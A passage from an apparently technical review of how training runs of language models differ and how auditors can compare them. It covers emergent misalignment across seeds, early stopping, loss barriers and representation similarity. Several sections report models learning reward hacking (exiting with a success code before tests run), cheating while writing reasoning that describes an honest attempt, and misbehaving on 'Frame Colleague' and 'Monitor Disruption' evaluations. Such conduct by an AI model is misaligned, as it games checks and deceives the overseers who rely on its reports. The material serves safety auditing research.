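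Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects on the two seeds, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. For Llama-3.1-70B, an effect of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the standard error on seed 200 was similar, z is 1.07 / 0.72, or about 1.5, giving a p-value of about 0.14, so the two results are compatible with the same underlying effect. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and, again assuming similar standard errors, about 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base.

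An effect can often be statistically significant in one seed and not in another, even when its true size is the same in both. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one of two seeds will give a significant result half the time.

The clearest sign of a difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classed as unaffected. Insecure code made this model slightly worse on one seed and slightly better on the other. The 0.70-point gap between the seeds gives a z of about 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. With eleven models, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 5% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

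These tests treat the fine-tuned copies as fixed, so they assess whether new completions would change the result but don't show what result a third seed would give. For Llama-3.1-70B, the standard deviation across the two seeds is 0.76 points, but two runs are too few to estimate the true value precisely. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 points to more than the whole ten-point scale. The experiment gives good evidence that some models are more susceptible than others, but only weak evidence about how much any one model varies across seeds.

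### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps. In most cases, the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so a developer could stop early and keep most of what the model had learned. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed with a significant effect, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. These checkpoints kept an average of 93% of task performance. Five of the seven kept at least 90%, and the other two kept 87% and 75%.

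The right time to stop training could differ between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 on one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 on the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who reused the first seed's stopping point on the second would have released a misaligned model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 on both seeds.

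Results also differed between seeds on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. One run of Llama-3.1-70B learned 93% of the task before its truthfulness dropped significantly. In the other run, truthfulness dropped before the model had made any measurable progress on the task, so early stopping could not help. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned 100% of the task before the drop on one seed and 6% on the other. These gaps are much wider than those in the final alignment scores, and they suggest that models trained with the same recipe can learn things in a different order.

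All of these results are weaker because a checkpoint counts as safe when its p-value is above 0.05. Such a p-value can mean that the insecure copy is fine, or that the test had too few answers to detect a problem. The final Llama-3.1-70B model on seed 100 counts as safe, despite an estimated effect of +0.99. A developer would do better to set a maximum acceptable effect and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

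Early stopping worked poorly when the training data were closer to the behaviour under test. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the task progress, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without it. With insecure code, only 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed had become misaligned. Results were more uniform when the training examples directly taught disregard for people's safety, which fits the idea that runs vary most in traits the training signal does not determine.

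### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can also lead to emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models given programming tasks from Anthropic's own training learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward through a loophole without doing the task. The models then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Outsiders could not exactly repeat the experiment because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks.

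In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute built an open version using two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They gave the models programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program end with a success code before the tests had run. In one variant, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, then left the loopholes out of the prompt. They ran the reinforcement learning in this second variant with two seeds per model.

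Both Olmo models learned to cheat on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did on either. The resulting misalignment varied more between seeds. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the four Olmo runs, first as an overall score and then for two of the evaluations included in it.

| Run | Overall | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
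| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Within each model, the seeds' overall scores differ by less than three percentage points, partly because their differences on individual evaluations cancel out. At both sizes, seed 1 did worse on Frame Colleague and seed 2 did worse on Monitor Disruption. The widest gap, 65% against 39%, is unlikely to be sampling noise. If each rate comes from 100 answers, which seems likely because the percentages are whole numbers, the gap is almost four standard errors. The other gaps in these two evaluations are less than two standard errors under the same assumption.

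Some of the variation may come from the choice of checkpoint. Golechha and colleagues picked each run's checkpoint by hand, right after cheating had peaked, so the checkpoints may come from different stages of training.

In a third version, which the researchers ran by accident, models received both the documents and the prompt describing the loopholes. This time all four models learned to cheat. For Olmo 7B, seed 2 had the higher rate on Frame Colleague, 71% against 44%. A seed that gives a worse model under one recipe may not do so under another, so developers can't find "good" seeds and reuse them with other recipes.

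Changing the training setup also affected how easy the cheating was to see. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to their starting values. In runs with a stronger penalty, Golechha and colleagues found less misalignment, but the models still cheated and more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt. An auditor who relies on the written reasoning could therefore catch the cheating under one setting and miss it under another.

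Other researchers later trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, without the documents or hints, using only reinforcement learning on a more varied set of programming tasks. Both models learned to cheat but showed essentially no wider misalignment. Their scores on the Anthropic study's six evaluations stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers listed too few seeds as one possible reason, since a handful of runs can all miss a rare outcome.

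### How an early lead grows

Schreiber and Goldstein measured separate runs, as did Golechha and colleagues, but two seeds per model are too few to show why runs diverge. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, offers a possible explanation using a toy model of reinforcement learning. The model predicts that seeds will differ, but it provides no measurement of that difference in a language model.

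Suppose a model can respond to a task in three ways. Methods 1 and 2 both succeed and earn a reward of r, while response 3 fails and earns less. The model has an adjustable score uᵢ for each response, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The average reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Raising uᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and reduces each other probability pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives its slope with respect to uᵢ, which is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Training moves each score in proportion to this slope:

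duᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A response therefore gains more when it earns more than average and when the model already uses it often. Now compare the two successful methods. The logarithm of p₁/p₂ equals u₁ − u₂, and both methods earn r, so

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(r − r̄)

As long as the model sometimes fails, r̄ is below r and the last factor is positive. If method 1 is ahead, its lead grows, even though it earns no higher reward.

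For example, suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.12 for method 1, 0.08 for method 2 and 0.80 for failure. The log-ratio then grows at an initial rate of 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. According to the equations, when the model succeeds on 90% of its attempts, it uses method 1 for about 69% of them and method 2 for about 21%. At 99% success, the figures are 89% and 10%. A run that started with the two methods' probabilities swapped would have the same success rate throughout but would end up using method 2 for 89% of its attempts, so the developer could not distinguish the two runs by their rewards.

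If the two methods start level, the equation keeps them level forever. Real training breaks the tie, because it estimates the slope from a limited number of sampled answers. In Geodesic's version, the model samples G answers at each step, and each score changes by

η · (nᵢ/G)(rᵢ − r̂)

where nᵢ is the number of answers that used response i, r̂ is the average reward in the sample and η is the step size. Suppose each method has a probability of 0.1 and the model samples eight answers. If one answer uses method 1 and the other seven fail, method 1's score rises by 0.109η and method 2's stays where it was. Method 1 is now ahead, so the model is more likely to sample it at the next step. In about two thirds of such samples, one method will appear more often than the other.

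Geodesic simulated many training runs that started with equal scores for two methods. Some runs ended up mostly using method 1 and others mostly using method 2. The final policies varied less when each update used more samples and changed the scores by a smaller amount, because the updates then followed the exact gradient more closely.

When one method earns more reward, sampling can instead affect how soon a run learns it. In another simulation, an honest approach earned a reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, and a hack earned 1. Under the exact equations, a model that rarely used the hack at the start learned the honest approach first and switched to the hack only after much more training. With sampling, some runs found the hack early and learned it straight away. So if a developer stops every run after the same number of steps, some may be honest and others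 may hack. With enough training, the exact equations always lead to the hack, so these differences should disappear as every run comes to use it.

The same equations apply if the three responses are replaced by three motives. Geodesic simulated a model with an aligned motive and a misaligned one that led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two improved at exactly the same rate on the training task, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well elsewhere. An auditor who tested these models only on tasks like those in training would wrongly conclude that they were the same.

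Geodesic stresses that this does not prove that language models behave the same way. In the toy model, each response has its own score, and training on one task affects nothing else. A language model uses the same weights for many behaviours, and developers train it on many tasks at once, some of which may favour one of the methods.

### Choosing between ready-made policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, brought these equations closer to real language models. They proved that if training only changes how often a model uses each of several fixed policies, its use of any policy with less than the highest reward falls toward zero. Among policies that share the highest reward, any that starts out used more often than another keeps increasing its lead.

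They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to switch between two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model acted as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Over five seeds, the model came to act almost always as Alice. Its average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Since accuracy can't be negative, every seed must have scored zero on questions labelled B, which means that all five converged on the same behaviour.

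The measured agreement between seeds arose because Alice earned rewards on questions labelled A and Bob earned none, so chance in the first few steps could not change which character would win. The result also held for a model with 27 billion parameters. In a version with twenty characters, training on three kinds of question selected the only character that answered all three.

One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to testing the case in which two policies earn the same reward. They fine-tuned a model on data from three characters, which refused questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026 and supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the data respectively. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions dated 2025, which the last two characters both answer, so those two earn the same reward. Afterwards, the model used the 2025 character 81% of the time, which means the ratio between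 the two had risen from three to one in the data to at least four to one. This fits the prediction that a lead grows. However, the researchers had built the lead in, so the experiment doesn't show how often chance would create one.

### Tracking traits during a run

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the training of a full language model. It considers GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With each batch, the weight of a behaviour on a logarithmic scale changes by

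Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the group, and κη is a constant of the recipe. The rule has the same form as the one in Geodesic's toy model. In the report's tests, the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was informative about its later behaviour, but some traits became much more or less common. Combining a trait's initial frequency with its advantage gave better predictions. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs.

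A forecast like this would help an auditor who has examined a model before reinforcement learning and wants to know which traits are likely to spread. But it uses only the starting model and the reward, so it makes the same prediction for every seed, and any differences between seeds become part of its error. The 318 runs probably also differed in more than their seeds, in which case the scatter in their results overstates how much runs of one recipe vary.

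Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread even if the reward never mentions it. They derived the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, for a model in training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in s for a given answer. It is zero for a trait that anyone can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever model produced it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is then 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, and the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. The result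 is the same whether the update rewarded flattery itself or something else that flattering answers tend to share.

To test the Price equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and by the end of training it accepted almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test. When the suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect at the end of training. Always following suggestions that were correct 25% of the time would have had no advantage over random guessing. The equation matched the final change, averaged over three seeds, to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always copying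 the suggestion.

Soubki and colleagues also applied the equation to features in a 2-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, and followed 15 of these through 20 updates. The equation's estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active.

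The experiments used three seeds per condition to check the equation, and did not study how much the seeds differed. The equation can account for a change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the updated model. An auditor with checkpoints from two runs could still use it to find the updates at which a trait began to spread in one run but not the other.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework breaks down changes within a single run, so measuring how much seeds differ would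 require comparing the breakdowns of several runs of the same recipe.

The most direct test of the toy model would be to repeat reinforcement learning many times from one starting model. Geodesic suggests giving the model a harmless habit that does not affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and varying how often the habit appears at the start. If early differences in frequency grow in language models as they do in the toy model, a habit that starts in half of the answers should become dominant in some runs and rare in others.

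## Comparing the weights of two runs

An auditor who has the weights of two runs might want to compare them directly, since weights determine a model's response to every input, while behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone has tried. Subtracting one set of weights from the other reveals little, because two runs can store the same computation in different places. Researchers instead mix the two sets and measure how well the resulting model performs.

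### The loss barrier

Let A and B be the weights of two runs with the same architecture. For any number t between 0 and 1, the mixture

(1 − t)·A + t·B

is also a complete set of weights. It equals A at t = 0, B at t = 1 and the plain average at t = 0.5. The researcher chooses a dataset and measures the loss L of the mixture at evenly spaced values of t. From each result they subtract the interpolated loss of the two ends, and the largest difference is the loss barrier:

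barrier = max over t of [ L((1 − t)A + tB) − (1 − t)·L(A) − t·L(B) ]

Suppose A has a loss of 2.00, B has a loss of 2.20, and the mixtures at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have losses of 2.30, 2.90 and 2.60. The interpolated losses at these points are 2.05, 2.10 and 2.15, so the differences are 0.25, 0.80 and 0.45. The barrier is the largest difference, 0.80. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token. A barrier of 0.80 therefore means that the worst mixture assigns the correct token, on a geometric average, about 45% (e^−0.80) of the probability that the original models assign it.

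Two runs are *linearly mode connected* if they have similar losses and the barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" here is a low-loss solution that training has reached.

### Curved and straight paths

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that curved paths of nearly constant loss join separately trained image classifiers. One way to build such a path uses a third set of weights, C, as a control point:

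(1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·C + t²·B

The path still starts at A and ends at B. The researcher keeps A and B fixed and trains C until the loss is low all along the curve.

A low-loss curved path between two runs is weak evidence that they are alike, since the search for one can bend it around regions of high loss. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier theorems to show that in a large enough network, some low-loss path joins any two low-loss solutions, even if they use entirely different mechanisms. A low barrier along the straight line between them is stronger evidence because that path is fixed.

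The error rate usually rises sharply along the straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks, but a short period of shared training can remove this barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with different data orders. When the copies shared only their initial weights, the error rate along the line rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. The barrier was lower when the copies separated later. The researchers tested 30 points on each line and counted two copies as connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points. ResNet-20, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, met this standard when the copies shared the first 3% of training, while ResNet-50,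 a larger one trained on ImageNet, needed 20%.

Linearly connected models can still give different answers. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 classifiers shared the first 10% of their training but varied almost as much as independent ones. Their networks and settings differed from those behind the 3% result, but if that result also holds for them, the classifiers were linearly connected and disagreed on roughly a tenth of the test images.

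### Matching the neurons of two runs

A high barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. The two-neuron network used earlier, y = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), has the weights (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3), and a copy with its neurons swapped has (1, −1, −3, 1, 0, 2). Their average is (1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5), which computes −max(0, x − 0.5). For inputs of 0, 1 and 2, both networks return 0, 2 and 1, while the average returns 0, −0.5 and −1.5. If the loss is the mean squared error from the original outputs, it is zero for both networks and (0 + 6.25 + 6.25)/3, or about 4.17, for the average. Swapping the copy's neurons back removes this barrier.

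*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduces three ways to find such swaps in real networks. The fastest reorders B's neurons to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so the closest ordering is the one with the largest sum of products of corresponding weights. In the example, this sum is −10 with the neurons swapped and 16 with them in the right order.

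Deep networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next. Finding the best combination of orderings is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and requires no data. The second method pairs neurons with similar activations on the training examples. The third searches for the ordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, which takes much more computation.

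Matching works better in wider networks, which have more neurons in each layer. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. A failed search does not prove that no suitable ordering exists, because ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orderings, too many to check them all.

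In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that very wide networks can be averaged without first matching their neurons. Researchers had assumed that width helps by providing more orderings of the neurons to choose from. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 with it, though three trials are too few to establish which is better. The loss barrier without matching was only 0.09 after the researchers rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's low confidence.

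They traced this to the individual layers. In a wide enough network, each layer of the averaged model produces roughly the average of the two original layers' outputs, shrunk by a factor that depends on the layer's depth. The averaged model therefore behaves like an ensemble, which runs both models and combines their predictions. This makes a low barrier harder to interpret, because an ensemble can work well even if its members reach their answers differently. In very wide networks, a low barrier may only mean that the two sets of weights don't interfere with each other.

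Even matched runs differ in some ways. The barrier records the worst mixture on the line, which is usually near the middle, but *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best and found small peaks in accuracy near the ends. For ResNet-20 at 16 times its usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other matched run raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction had no such effect. Moving between identical runs would have changed nothing, so each run must have learned something useful that the other lacked.

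### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough to match the weights of two transformers, the architecture used in most language models, because transformer weights can also change in other ways without affecting the outputs. For example, an attention head uses some of its weight matrices only as the product of a pair, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

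Rewriting weights in this way can make the barrier arbitrarily high in some cases, as Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. For example, a network that computes y = a·b·x returns x when both weights are 1, and also when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Averaging these two solutions gives weights of 50.5 and 0.505, so the averaged network returns about 25.5x instead of x. Replacing 100 and 0.01 with a larger number and its reciprocal increases the error, without limit.

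In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for these additional symmetries. They reordered neurons and attention heads, and also rotated the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to), adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate. They then searched for the reorderings and rotation that gave mixtures near the middle of the line the lowest loss. This produced the first low-barrier straight lines between independently trained GPT-2 models, using small six-layer versions. The last column of the table converts each barrier into the probability that the worst mixture gives the correct token, as a share of the original probability.

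| Alignment | Barrier | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 1% |
| Matching activations | 4.04 | 2% |
| Learned, reordering only | 1.58 | 21% |
| Matching weights | 1.57 | 21% |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.41 | 66% |

Most of the apparent distance between the two runs therefore came from how they stored their computations. The remaining barrier is substantial for a language model, although the same method reduced it to zero for small image transformers.

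Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, found similar barriers on five text datasets. They trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. After alignment, pairs trained with the same optimiser had straight-line barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced those barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

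A bent path could also join an AdamW model to a Muon model, each with about 50 million parameters. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the path, while the *stable rank* of one weight matrix, which measures how evenly it acts in different directions, rose from 61 to 140. Low-loss paths can therefore join models from different recipes even when their weights have quite different structures. Such a path does not always exist, because Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-neuron example in which every path between the AdamW and Muon solutions crosses a barrier. DeepSeek-V3 is over ten thousand times larger than their largest language models, so barriers between runs at its size could be very different.

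### What a barrier reveals about mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues studied whether connectivity reveals how models reach their answers. They call two models mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same kinds of change to the input. To create models with different mechanisms, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images whose position indicated the correct class. Models trained on these images relied on the box, while models trained on ordinary images relied on the picture. They found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of model but no straight ones, even after matching the models' neurons.

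Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight low-loss line joins two models, after allowing for symmetries, the models must use different mechanisms. They showed this for a simple network with one hidden layer, and their experiments supported it in larger ones. They do not claim the converse that an auditor would prefer, which is that connected models use the same mechanism. They note that linear models are an exception.

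Suppose a linear model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the test data. Run A has weights (1, 0) and uses only x₁, while run B has weights (0, 1) and uses only x₂. Every mixture of their weights, (1 − t, t), returns (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂, which is correct whenever the inputs are equal, so the loss barrier between the runs is zero. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A returns 1 and B returns 0.

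Measuring the barrier on this revealing input doesn't expose the difference between A and B. If the correct answer is 1, the squared error is 0 for A, 1 for B and t² for the mixture. Interpolating between the losses of A and B gives t, which is never less than t², so the barrier is zero. Only the separate losses of A and B show the difference, so an auditor should always check them alongside the barrier.

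Lubana and colleagues regard exceptions like this as mainly theoretical in neural networks. In a simplified setting, they found that a straight line can connect two mechanisms only if they are similarly complex. Two different shortcuts could be similarly complex.

A low barrier between a model and its fine-tuned version can be a sign that fine-tuning failed to remove a flaw. The researchers trained classifiers on data in which 60% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned models scored 75.8% on images without a box, but 17.5% when the box appeared in a random position. When the researchers replaced the picture and left the box in place, the models still predicted the class indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. In related experiments, models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates generally stayed linearly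 connected to the originals and kept relying on the box. A developer who has tried to remove a flaw by fine-tuning should therefore test for the flaw again if the barrier is low.

### Groups of fine-tuned language models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, provide the best evidence that barriers can help an auditor. They studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their seed, which determined the data order and the initial weights of a new output layer. For each pair, they measured the loss at 11 points on the line between the two models' weights, using 512 ordinary MNLI examples. They then grouped the models by the highest barrier on any part of that line.

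The models formed a group of 88 and a group of 12, with low barriers inside each group and higher ones between them. Their average accuracy on MNLI was almost the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed more on HANS, a test that includes pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share their main words although the second does not follow from the first. On such pairs, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The smaller group mostly ignored word order and grammar, while the larger group used grammar but made other mistakes because of it. Barriers measured on ordinary data therefore revealed a difference in generalisation that MNLI accuracy barely showed.

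The groups were less useful for predicting a particular model's score. HANS scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so two models from it would typically differ by about 12 points. An auditor could reasonably expect a finding about one model's general strategy to hold for others in its group, but would need to measure each model's failure rate.

Results also varied between tasks. Models trained to recognise paraphrases formed two groups, but the groups' average scores on a test with rearranged words differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models was separate from the rest, and it generalised better than all of them. For MNLI, the distance between two models' weights also separated the groups well, so measuring the barrier may not always be necessary.

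Juneja and colleagues also built a curved path between two MNLI models that generalised differently. The MNLI loss was nearly constant along this path, but performance on HANS got much worse. Models along a path can therefore do well on ordinary data but handle unusual inputs badly.

### From connectivity to path dependence

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk uses these studies to make a prediction about larger models. Kirk argues that if fine-tuning always produces linearly connected models, they probably use similar mechanisms, and the process has low path dependence. Fine-tuned versions of BERT were often disconnected, but Kirk says that those of RoBERTa and T5, which had longer pretraining, appeared to be connected.

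Kirk's explanation is that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run uses it. With less pretraining, several sets look equally good, and which one a run uses depends on chance. The largest language models of the time had made only one pass through their data and were far from convergence, so Kirk expected different fine-tuning runs of these models to generalise differently. He expected smaller models trained on more data to be more consistent. Kirk presents all of this as speculation that experiments could test.

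The argument requires two separate claims about mechanisms. The prediction for the largest models depends on disconnected runs having different mechanisms, as Lubana and colleagues conjecture. The hope that longer pretraining would make runs consistent depends on the converse, that connected runs have similar mechanisms. The linear example above shows that the converse doesn't hold in general. A barrier between two runs is therefore a reason to doubt that an audit finding carries over from one to the other, but the lack of a barrier is a weaker reason to assume that it does.

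The evidence about pretraining is also weaker than Kirk suggests. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned RoBERTa models, but the barriers between these models were about as high as those between BERT models, so the result doesn't show that the RoBERTa models were connected. Kirk also cites a study in which later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa were more likely to produce connected models, but notes that each experiment used only one pair of models.

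Besides pretraining length, the random starting weights of BERT's new output layer may explain much of the split. Juneja and colleagues largely removed the groups without any further pretraining, by training that layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole network. A language model that keeps its existing output layer during fine-tuning doesn't have this source of randomness.

The behavioural tests of fine-tuned models described earlier gave mixed results. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results suggest low path dependence after a shared pretraining run, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B depended on the seed. Neither study isolated the effect of pretraining length. To do that, researchers could take checkpoints from several stages of one pretraining run, fine-tune each with many seeds, and measure both the barriers between the resulting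 models and their behaviour on unusual inputs. If Kirk is right, runs from later checkpoints should have lower barriers between them and behave more alike.

### Rare behaviour and the choice of data

A barrier is calculated from the average loss on a chosen dataset, so, like an overall error rate, it can miss rare behaviour. If a flaw raises a mixture's loss by 10 on one input in 100,000, the average rises by only 0.0001. A random sample of 512 examples, the number Juneja and colleagues used, would contain an affected input about 0.5% of the time.

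The result can also change with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained an AdamW model and a Muon model on one text collection, then tested mixtures of the two on that collection and on another. The mixtures had slightly higher losses than the interpolated values on the original collection, but some had lower losses on the other. Ainsworth and colleagues warn that merged models may forget rare examples and recommend auditing them thoroughly before use.

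Barriers on ordinary data are more useful for deciding which models to examine than barriers on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Measuring the barrier on harmful requests already involves testing both runs on them, and the mixtures add little to what those tests show about B. Juneja and colleagues compared all pairs of their 100 MNLI models in 114 GPU-hours, without needing any examples of the behaviour that turned out to differ. An auditor who found similar groups among several runs could then examine at least one model from each group.

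## Comparing internal representations across runs

An auditor can compare two runs by giving both models the same inputs and comparing their activations. This doesn't require mixing their weights and, unlike the loss barrier, also works for models with different architectures. As with weights, comparing activations number by number would reveal little, so researchers compare relations among the inputs instead. They check whether two prompts that produce similar activations in run A also do so in run B.

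### Two measures of similarity

An auditor who gives m inputs to run A and records the activations at one layer can make a table, K_A, with a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations, which is large when the activations point in the same direction. Subtracting the average activation beforehand gives the centred table K̄_A, in which features common to all the inputs no longer count as similarity. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how closely the centred tables of two runs match:

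CKA = Σᵢⱼ (K̄_A)ᵢⱼ (K̄_B)ᵢⱼ / (‖K̄_A‖ · ‖K̄_B‖)

Here ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating all of a run's activations, or multiplying them by the same number, doesn't change the score.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, relied mainly on *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each input i, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in run A, N_A(i), and does the same for run B. The overlap is the share of neighbours that the two runs have in common:

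overlap = (1/mk) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Take a layer with a single neuron, five prompts and k = 2.

| Prompt | Activation in A | Activation in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |

The runs share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5. With only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of activations, which is 0.74.

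CKA depends on the distances between activations, while the overlap depends only on which inputs are closest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that stretching the distances without changing their order leaves every neighbour in place but can bring CKA close to zero. CKA guarantees identical neighbours only when it is exactly 1.

Whether two representations count as the same depends on which differences one ignores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim of convergence is incomplete until it specifies those differences. If any invertible linear transformation is allowed, the claim can become trivial, because when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, such a transformation can usually turn one run's activations into the other's exactly. If only transformations that preserve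 every distance are allowed, models of different widths will almost never match. CKA and neighbour overlap lie between these extremes.

### Chance similarity and how to remove it

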